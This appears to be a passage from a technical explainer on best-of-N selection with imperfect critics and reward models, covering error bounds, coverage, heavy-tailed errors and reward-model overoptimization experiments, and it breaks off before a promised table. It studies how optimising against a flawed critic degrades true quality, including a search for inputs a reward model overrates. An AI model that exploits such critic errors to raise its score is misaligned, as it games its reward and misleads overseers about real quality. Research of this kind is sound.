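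Bounds that combine an average error with a coverage factor also exist for training a generator on a critic's scores. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), one factor is the variance of the critic's error over the labelled candidates, which ignores any constant the critic adds to every score. The other measures how poorly those candidates cover the distributions between the one that training would reach with the critic and the one it would reach with the true return. More labels shrink the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

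### A loss that no selection rule can avoid

Even a cleverer rule than "take the highest score" can't avoid all loss, as an example shows. Suppose a critic gives every answer a score of 0.5, and the generator writes answers from a certain group 10% of the time. The true return of the answers in this group is 0.532 in one world and 0.468 in another. All other answers have a true return of exactly 0.5 in both worlds. The critic's mean squared error is about 0.0001 in either world, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.01.

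A selection rule receives the same scores in both worlds, so it picks an answer from the group with the same probability $q$ in both. It loses $0.032(1-q)$ in the better world against a target that always picks from the group, and $0.032q$ in the worse world against a target that never does. These losses sum to 0.032, so for any rule at least one of them is 0.016 or more. Drawing more candidates doesn't help, because they all have the same score.

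Huang and colleagues prove a general version. For any base distribution and any selection rule, there are a true return, a critic with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$ and a target with coverage coefficient at most $C$ for which the return lost is at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The theorem requires $C$ to be at least 16 and no larger than the base distribution allows. The proof also uses a critic that gives every answer the same score, then chooses true returns that make the rule do badly, based on how the rule responds to that critic. If the rule strays far from the base distribution, the proof makes the answers the rule favours worse than average, so copying the generator would have done better. If the rule stays close, the proof gives high returns to answers that a target further from the base distribution would have favoured.

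For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 10$, the floor $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is about 0.03, ignoring constants. The theorem's range stops just short of $C = 10$, but the two-world example has exactly these values, and its loss is at least half the floor.

### The guarantee for best-of-N

Write $J$ for the average true return of a distribution and $R_{\max}$ for the highest possible return. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N satisfies

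$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi_{\text{BoN}}) \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{R_{\max}\,\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}}_{\text{coverage term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{error term}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The result holds once N exceeds a constant multiple of $C^{\pi^\star}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$.

The proof compares best-of-N with a hypothetical rejection sampler that uses the target distribution and the same pool of candidates. The sampler goes through the candidates in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to $\pi^\star(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and returns the first one accepted. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the sampler caps this ratio at some value $M$. It fails to imitate the target in two cases: when a draw from the target would have a ratio above $M$, which has probability at most $C^{\pi^\star}/M$, and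 when the sampler rejects every candidate, which has probability about $e^{-N/M}$. Setting $M$ to $N/\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$ gives the coverage term.

Best-of-N always scores at least as high as this rival, since it takes the highest score in the same pool. Under each procedure, the average score differs from the average true return by at most the critic's average error. This error is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ for best-of-N and of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon^2}$ for the rival. The rival's bound is no larger because N must exceed the coverage coefficient $C^{\pi^\star}$. The proof of the $2\varepsilon$ limit for a fixed pool uses the same argument, but with the largest error instead of average errors.

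Poor coverage limits best-of-N even when the critic is perfect. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) analyses best-of-N with exact returns between 0 and 1. It uses the tail version of coverage, the probability that a solution drawn from the target is at least $M$ times as likely under the target as under the generator. If this probability is at most one half, $2M\log(1/\delta)$ candidates are enough to come within that probability plus $\delta$ of the target's average return. For example, if no solution is more than ten times as likely under the target as under the generator, about 100 candidates are enough to come within 0.01. The paper also shows that good coverage is necessary, by constructing for any generator and target a pass-or-fail task on which poor coverage lowers the return of best-of-N.

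With an imperfect critic, one of the two terms grows as the other shrinks. The table gives both for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a coverage coefficient of 10 and returns between 0 and 1, ignoring constants.

| Candidates | Coverage term | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

The terms are equal at

$$N \approx \left(\frac{R_{\max}\,C^{\pi^\star}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3},$$

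which is about 280 here. The guaranteed loss is then of order $\left(R_{\max}\,C^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon^2\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)\right)^{1/3}$, or about 0.17. (Adding the two terms gives 0.33, but a factor of two means little when the formula already omits constants.) At 10,000 candidates the bound allows the loss of the entire return.

The guarantee for best-of-N is about five times the floor, and this ratio grows as critics improve, because the floor shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but the guarantee only roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. If the error falls tenfold to 0.001, the floor drops from 0.03 to 0.003, while the guarantee drops only from 0.17 to 0.04. Best-of-N needs about 1,700 candidates to reach that lower guarantee.

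An error of 0.01 also requires a very accurate critic. When a critic gives only pass-or-fail verdicts, $\varepsilon^2$ is the share of wrong verdicts, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means one wrong verdict in 10,000. Hou's faulty verifier got one in ten wrong and chose among 32 answers. The error term for that case is 1.8, which is more than the largest possible loss of 1, while the actual loss was 24 percentage points. The theorem is a better guide to how the loss changes with N and $\varepsilon$ than to its size.

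### Where the two-thirds rate comes from

A sharper proof can't remove the slower rate, because Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-N does no better. This happens because some solutions can be extremely rare even when the coverage coefficient is modest.

In their construction, the list of possible answers is infinite. The generator writes answer $i$ with probability $3/4^i$, which is 75% for the first, 19% for the second and 5% for the third. The target's probabilities fall more slowly, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, so each answer's ratio of target to generator probability is twice the one before. If this doubling stops after answer 27, the coverage coefficient is exactly 10, but the answers beyond that point are 134 million times as likely under the target as under the generator.

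Now suppose that only the answers from some point onwards have any value, and that the target delivers one with probability $1/(2N)$. The generator writes one with probability $1/(4N^2)$, so a pool of N contains one with probability at most $1/(4N)$, half the target's probability. Every selection rule therefore loses at least $1/(4N)$ of the value. A larger pool reduces this loss but is more likely to contain a candidate that the critic overrates by $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. This loss and the loss from overrating are of similar size when N is about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, and both are then of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

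For every pool size there is therefore some problem with a loss of at least this order, up to logarithms. The bad problem is different for different pool sizes, so a developer who understood the problem in detail might still choose N well. Knowing only the critic's average error and the coverage coefficient isn't enough. (A more elaborate selection rule from the same work does reach the floor up to a constant.)

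Best-of-N does better when no solution is very rare compared with its probability under the target. The *uniform coverage coefficient* $C_\infty^{\pi^\star}$ is the largest ratio $\pi^\star(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all solutions, instead of the average ratio. Once N is at least this large, the guarantee becomes

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi_{\text{BoN}}) \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,e^{-N/C_\infty^{\pi^\star}} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

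The coverage term now falls exponentially in $N$, so a much smaller pool is enough. The best $N$ is about $C_\infty^{\pi^\star}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, which gives a loss of order $\sqrt{C_\infty^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon^2\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}$. This loss matches the floor's dependence on $\varepsilon$ up to the logarithm.

The average and uniform coefficients are equal on pass-or-fail tasks when the target is the generator's own distribution restricted to correct answers. If the generator answers correctly 10% of the time, every correct answer is ten times as likely under the target, so both coefficients are 10. With 46 candidates, the chance that none is correct is 0.8%, and the error term is 0.07, about twice the floor. Keeping the constants from the full proof raises the guarantee to about 0.15. Huang and colleagues suspect that the equal coefficients explain why well-tuned best-of-N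 did about as well as their own rule on maths and multiple-choice questions. They expect the uniform coefficient to be far larger than the average one when returns are finer-grained, for instance when a grader marks the whole proof rather than just the final answer.

### A small average error with a large loss

The error term $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ isn't an artefact of Cauchy–Schwarz either. Huang and colleagues give an example with only three possible answers. With the running values of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a coverage coefficient of 10, and with the flawed answer's frequency set for a pool of 10,000, it looks like this:

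| Answer | How often the generator writes it | True return | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.995% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.978 |
| Flawed | 0.005% | 0 | 1 |

The critic is almost perfect by the usual measure, mean squared error. Its error is 0.0001, half from a small underestimate of the good answer and half from a large overestimate of the flawed one. A test set of 1,000 answers would probably not include the flawed one.

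The target always delivers the good answer. Best-of-N with 46 candidates loses 0.01 on average, mostly because the pool sometimes contains no good answer. With 10,000 candidates, the pool includes the flawed answer 39% of the time. The critic then prefers it to the good ones, so the average loss is 0.39. With 100,000 candidates, the loss is 0.99. The loss grows because best-of-N increasingly delivers an answer for which the critic's average error is almost uninformative. Poor coverage of the target isn't the cause, since one answer in ten is good.

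The same thing can happen at any average error above zero if the flawed answer is rarer and the pool larger. For a pool size fixed in advance, a critic with low enough training error makes the error term as small as one likes, but once the critic is fixed, selecting from a larger pool may still lose nearly all the value, however small the critic's average error. A procedure that can raise an answer's probability without limit could return the flawed answer every time.

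### Counting wins instead of adding up returns

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring both the critic and the result differently. They judge the critic by its pairwise ordering error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the chance that it misorders two random draws from the generator. They judge the result by its *win rate*, the probability that a delivered answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the generator, with ties counting half:

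$$W(\pi) = \Pr\big(r(y) > r(y')\big) + \tfrac12\Pr\big(r(y) = r(y')\big), \qquad y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

The loss is the target's win rate minus that of the delivered answers. For best-of-N, they prove that

$$W(\pi^\star) - W(\hat\pi_{\text{BoN}}) \;\lesssim\; N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

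The last term is the *excess mass*,

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\max\left(\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - M,\; 0\right)\right].$$

This quantity is the part of the target's probability that exceeds $M$ times the generator's, so a procedure that can raise the generator's probabilities at most $M$-fold cannot reproduce it. It is zero if the target gives no solution more than $M$ times the probability the generator does.

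The proof again uses an imaginary rival and the N-fold limit. But the critic's disagreement with the truth about a pair of answers is at most 1, however much their returns differ. Best-of-N can therefore make disagreements at most N times as frequent, and the proof needs no Cauchy–Schwarz step, so the error term contains $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ where the bound on returns has a square root.

For every selection rule, the worst-case loss in win rate is at least a constant times the minimum over $M$ of $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithm. The construction behind this bound resembles the one for average return. The critic gives every answer the same score, and the only good answers form a small set that the rule seldom picks. The construction assumes that no single answer has positive probability,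 an idealisation of the very large number of texts a language model can write.

The excess mass is at most $C^{\pi^\star}/M$. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the best N is therefore about $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$, and the loss is of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$. With a coverage coefficient of 10 and one misordered pair in 10,000, the loss is about 0.03 at 316 candidates. Real critics misorder far more pairs. At one pair in ten, the error term already reaches 1 with ten candidates. Like the other guarantee, this one describes how the loss grows but is too loose to predict it.

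The pool can still be too large. The error term grows with N, so the optimality of best-of-N depends on tuning here too.

### A rare answer worth a great deal

Best-of-N falls short of the best possible rule in one result and nearly matches it in the other, and both results are correct. Suppose one in 1,000 of a generator's answers is a breakthrough with a true return of 1, and the returns of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The critic scores the ordinary answers exactly but gives the breakthrough a 0. It misorders only about one pair of answers in 500.

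With 1,000 candidates, best-of-N delivers the best of the ordinary answers, which has a true return of about 0.1. Compare it with a target that always delivers the breakthrough:

| Measure | Target | Best-of-1,000 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Win rate against the generator | 0.9995 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |

The user has lost 90% of the possible return but almost none of the possible win rate. An excellent ordinary answer already beats nearly everything the generator produces, so replacing it with a breakthrough would raise the win rate only slightly.

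Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier lower bounds rely on rare answers that contribute a great deal to the average return but hardly affect the win rate. They also prove that a small pairwise error doesn't prevent a loss in average return. In their construction, the critic gives the same top score to a group of answers, a small fraction of which are worthless. If returns have no upper limit, the loss in average return can be arbitrarily large while the pairwise error and the excess mass both approach zero.

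The assumptions about the critic also differ, which probably matters as much as the choice of goal. A critic with a mean squared error of 0.0001 can overrate an answer that comes up one time in 20 by 0.045. If that answer is actually of middling quality but the critic ranks it first, the pairwise error is about 0.05, however small the difference in returns. So a critic with a pairwise error of 0.0001 can't make this mistake. Medium-sized errors on fairly rare answers force best-of-N into the two-thirds rate, and a strict limit on misordered pairs rules out many of these errors.

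### Choosing between the two measures

For pass-or-fail tasks, the choice between win rate and average return hardly matters, because the loss in one is a fixed multiple of the loss in the other. The disagreement is about tasks with many grades of quality.

The case for win rate starts from how developers build critics of open-ended text. Human raters usually say which of two answers they prefer, without scoring either one. Developers then fit scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between their returns. Sriraman and Block doubt that a true numerical return exists when nobody ever observes one. Even if one exists, recovering it can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the largest return. Win rate is defined by comparisons, which raters already supply and popular chatbot benchmarks report, and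 best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

Huang and colleagues defend squared error on the grounds that it is the most common measure of a critic's error and that existing training methods already reduce it. They accept that it may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be too pessimistic as a result. Its main advantage is that a small squared error limits the loss in average return, given coverage and a suitable selection rule. When returns are quantities with units, such as running time saved or money earned, a user has good reason to care about their average. A search for faster code or a new drug is mostly a search for rare, valuable answers, and a win rate against the generator would not reveal a failure to find one.

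Part of that insensitivity comes from comparing answers with the generator's own output. Sriraman and Block extend their theorem to win rates against another distribution, such as a stronger model. The error term grows by a factor of up to $L$, the largest ratio of that model's probability for an answer to the generator's. In the breakthrough example, $L$ would be 1,000 for a model that always wrote the breakthrough. Against that model, the target would tie every time, for a win rate of 0.5, and best-of-N's ordinary answers would never win.

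## When do more candidates make the result worse?

The best-of-N bound lets the winner's average error grow with $\sqrt N$, but the actual error can be smaller. As the pool grows, the chosen solutions may keep getting better, stop improving or get worse, depending on which candidates the critic scores highest. The simplest case is a critic with only two possible scores.

### A critic that only accepts or rejects

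Suppose the critic accepts or rejects each answer, and the system submits a random accepted one. The generator is right with probability $p$, and the critic accepts right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. It therefore accepts a random answer with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that N attempts at a task succeed with probability

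$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracket is the chance that the critic accepts at least one of the N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. So with more attempts, accuracy approaches this share.

A critic that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has the same error rate as Hou's faulty verifier. With this critic, the ceiling is $0.27/(0.27+0.07)$, or about 79%, when the generator is right 30% of the time, but $0.018/(0.018+0.098)$, or about 16%, when it is right 2% of the time.

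| Attempts | Base rate 30%: pool has a right answer | Base rate 30%: system submits one | Base rate 2%: pool has a right answer | Base rate 2%: system submits one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% | 87% | 16% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 79% | 100% | 16% |

On the harder task, accepted wrong answers outnumber accepted right ones by more than five to one, so nearly all the loss at 100 attempts is selection loss. Cutting the false-accept rate from 10% to 1% would raise the ceiling from 16% to 65%. With no false accepts, as with a proof checker, the ceiling is 100% however many right answers the critic rejects, because the system can always try again.

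False rejections matter most when there are few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a coding agent solved 32.5% of issues in SWE-Bench Verified with one attempt per issue. Discarding the patches that a language model scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt when a correct patch was discarded.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily raise the limit on accuracy, because many of them often accept the same wrong answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote accepted fewer wrong answers, and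 accuracy rose by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

### When wrong answers have a cost

In this model, extra attempts never reduce the share of tasks solved, but they can leave the user worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

Suppose half of all tasks have a base success rate of 30% and the other half 2%. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and the system submits nothing and scores 0 if the critic rejects every attempt. With the same critic as before, the average score is 0.06 with one attempt per task and 0.10 with four. It is negative from 16 attempts onwards and approaches −0.05. The critic accepts an answer to most of the easy tasks within the first few attempts. Most of the answers it accepts later are for hard tasks, and most of those are wrong.

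*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in real programs. The critic was a coding benchmark's original test suite, and a program counted as correct if it passed a much larger hidden suite. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models, and at high enough penalties it was zero. The best number varied a lot between models, and for the Code Llama family it was much higher when the penalty was low.

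Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not reach the success rate that GPT-4o had with a single attempt.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* later used the same kind of test but measured the share of wrong programs that pass. This share rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible, because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If it is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 5% of its passing programs are wrong.

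Unlike a fixed test, a reward model has a passing threshold that a developer can adjust. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong maths answers from a 70-billion-parameter generator than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger generator.

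### What the top of the ranking contains

Ranking answers with a trained verifier dates back at least to 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues used one for maths word problems. With graded scores, the return can fall as the pool of candidates grows, because higher-scoring answers keep replacing the chosen one.

Let $u$ be a candidate's *score quantile*, the share of the generator's candidates that score below it, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true return of candidates at that quantile. If no scores tie, the quantiles of the N candidates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Candidate 1 wins if the other $N-1$ all fall below $u_1$, which has probability $u_1^{N-1}$. Each of the N candidates is equally likely to be the winner, so the average return of best-of-N is

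$$J_N = N\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(y_1)\,u_1^{N-1}\right] = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) build *Whether or Where?* on this identity, which they credit to Khalaf and colleagues. The identity shows that best-of-N depends on the critic only through the curve $Q$. As N grows, the weight $Nu^{N-1}$ moves towards the top scores, and for large pools the winner comes from the top $1/N$ of scores about 63% of the time. With 64 candidates, 47% of the weight is on the top 1% of scores.

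Suppose the critic ranks everything perfectly except that the top 1% of scores all belong to worthless candidates. Let $Q(u) = u$ up to 0.99 and zero above. The critic orders 98% of pairs correctly, and best-of-N does this:

| Candidates | Average true return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | below 0.001 |

The effect of one more candidate is

$$J_{N+1} - J_N = \int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

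A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner. A rise or fall in $Q$ at quantile $u$ matters if the old winner was below $u$ and the new one is above it. This happens with probability $u^N(1-u)$, which is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$. If $Q$ never falls, larger pools never lower the average return. Gui and colleagues also prove that the return has no more turning points than $Q$. So if $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, the return does too, and a system can safely stop at the first $N$ where another candidate no longer helps.

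If a critic's fault is confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, it changes the average return of the candidate chosen from a pool of $N$ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$ times the range of returns. This limit rises with $N$, so we can learn very little about pools of 1,000 by testing pools of ten, as with the rare broken program that got a perfect score.

Picking the highest-scoring answer can be more or less accurate than using a judge that accepts or rejects answers. On MATH-500, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured 86% to 93% accuracy when picking the answer with the highest combined score from a group of weak verifiers, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, the same method got about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

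### How the shape of the errors decides the outcome

An answer can get a very high score because it is good or because the critic made a large error. Suppose right answers have a true return of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the critic adds an independent error with probability density $g$. A right answer that scores $s$ had an error of $s-1$, and a wrong one had an error of $s$. The odds that the answer is right are therefore

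$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{g(s-1)}{g(s)}.$$

Whether more candidates make the result worse depends on how much rarer an error of $s$ is than an error of $s-1$ when $s$ is large. The table gives the chance that an answer is right when half of all answers are right. The Gaussian errors have a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace errors have a scale of 1, and the heavy-tailed errors follow a Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom.

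| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, each extra unit makes an error rarer by a growing factor, so a high enough score is near-certain evidence of a right answer. With Laplace errors, that factor is constant, so the evidence stops improving as the score rises. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

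Gui and colleagues prove the same three results for any bounded true return. As N grows, best-of-N approaches the best possible return with Gaussian errors, levels off above the generator's average with Laplace errors, and goes back to that average with heavy-tailed errors. The heavy-tailed case has a best pool size if some pool beats a random choice. For pass-or-fail answers with a base rate of one half, the best size is 5 candidates at one degree of freedom, 11 at three and 22 to 24 at five, almost regardless of how large the errors are.

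If even a tiny share of the critic's errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, the return eventually falls back to the average as the number of candidates, N, grows. With a smaller share, the decline starts at a larger N, so no finite test can rule out a later decline.

Gui and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 candidates, and the results matched the theory. They combined three distributions of true return, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and return, from 0.5 to 0.95, and simulated 20,000 pools for each of the 162 settings. The main 54 settings had uniformly distributed returns. Of these, 24 showed a clear decline as candidates were added, 20 were still rising at 512 candidates, and 10 had levelled off or were inconclusive. All 24 declines came from $t$ errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, which produced a decline at every correlation. Gaussian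 and Laplace errors produced no declines, and neither did $t$ errors with 30 degrees of freedom, for which the theory predicts a decline only beyond 512 candidates.

With a more accurate critic, the decline began at a larger pool size but still occurred. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best pool size from 12 to 32 candidates. The drop between the peak and 512 candidates shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true return.

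### An earlier warning about heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how the tail of the error distribution affects the average true return of candidates that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the errors are independent of the true return and have a much heavier tail, this average falls back to the average over all candidates. If the errors have a very light tail and the true return has no upper limit, the average true return of the selected candidates grows without limit.

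They also showed that staying close to the base distribution doesn't prevent the problem. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over delivered solutions. Suppose the generator produces a solution scoring above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion solutions. Raising their frequency to 1% adds about 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.15, less than that of best-of-2. Raising the frequency of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003. Almost all the delivered solutions are still ordinary, so the true return barely improves.

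Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one of the models, Starling-7B, would overrate, but found little to exploit. Using the best input 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. They took this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but warned that real errors are probably not independent of the true return.

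### When the largest errors fall on bad answers

If a critic's errors are not independent of whether an answer is right, even Gaussian errors can make best-of-N worse than a random choice. Suppose half of all answers are right, and right answers score 1 on average and wrong ones 0, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. Then two thirds of the answers that score 2 are right, but only 14% of those that score 4 and fewer than 2% of those that score 5. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more, so with enough candidates wrong answers fill the top of the ranking.

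Gui and colleagues prove that if one level of true return has the largest Gaussian errors, best-of-N eventually selects candidates of that level as N grows. They simulated 12 such settings. In the six where errors were largest on good candidates, the average return was highest at 512 candidates. In the six where errors were largest on bad candidates, four showed a clear decline as candidates were added, and in the worst case the average return ended below that of random choice. In one of those four settings, the critic ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, but the average return peaked at 32 candidates.

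### The rise and fall under learned reward models

Reward models show such declines. In the best-known measurement, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the user and defining its score as the true return. This model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on these labels, served as critics.

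Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution. For best-of-N the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With the base return set to zero, these curves fitted the true return:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The second curve is for reinforcement learning (RL), where the critic's score is the training reward. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the curves and depend on the critic. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows slowly with N, it can take far more candidates to lose the whole gain than to reach the peak. If the peak comes at 32 candidates, the gain returns to zero at about 60,000.

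Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data with at most 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger critics had a smaller $\beta$, so the return declined more slowly. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its return peaked at almost the same divergence.

They also noted that independent Gaussian noise can't explain the decline, which agrees with the first column of the table of error types. They thought the most likely cause was that strong selection finds answers unlike those in the critic's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the critic may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

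Later work supports the general shape of the curves but gives less reason to prefer the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve fit well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N curve, had a similar error.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the highest achievable return. In their model, true returns are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the critic learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. A share $q$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain is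 at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}.$$

The first limit grows in proportion to $d$, like the early part of Gao's curves. The second comes from the data. There is no evidence that responses missing from the comparisons are better than average, so the gain must come from responses that were compared. Once $K$ exceeds the second limit, further optimisation can't raise the bound.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true return and trained critics on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest average return reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest critic, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and one in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better. Lines in $\sqrt M$ and $M$ explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. For the larger critics, $\sqrt{\log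 M}$ was more clearly the best fit. Increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, so the peak rises slowly with more data.

### Declines in verified correctness

In these experiments, the true return is the output of a reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead checked answers against known solutions. A generator with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 candidate answers per question, and a reward model from 2023 chose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On hard reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

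With two small reward models from 2025, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell as candidates were added. Gui and colleagues tested one of them on the same benchmark with a different, 7-billion-parameter generator, and accuracy had fallen by only 0.7 points at 256 candidates, which is within the margin of error. So the generator probably matters as well as the critic, although the maximum pool size also differed.

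Gui and colleagues ran 16 such tests, with four reward models, two maths benchmarks and two input formats. The reward model received either the question and the answer or only the answer. The result clearly declined in only one test, in which the reward model Tulu-3 8B received only the answers on MATH-500.

To find the cause, they scored the same 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in two more formats. One replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, and the other paired each answer with the wrong question. In the table, *tail excess* is the accuracy of the top-scoring 1% of answers minus the average accuracy. Brackets show 95% intervals.

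| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Pairs in the right order | Tail excess (points) | Best pool size | Fall by 256 candidates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Placeholder question | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The missing question can't fully explain the decline, since the placeholder format also removed the question without causing a clear decline. The answer-only format also presented the answer as a message from the user instead of the assistant, which Gui and colleagues regard as an important possible cause. Another reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, kept improving up to 256 candidates in every format except the one with wrong questions, where its 2.3-point fall was within the margin of error.

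### Six bad tails, all in code

For a broader test, Gui and colleagues used a public collection of answers with known correctness. Four language models had written 32 answers per prompt for five tasks: maths, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs from MBPP+. Gui and colleagues scored the answers with 13 reward models, which gave 65 pairs of task and reward model. Here the tail excess covers the top four of the 32 answers.

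It was negative for six of the 65 pairs, all of them on the Python programs:

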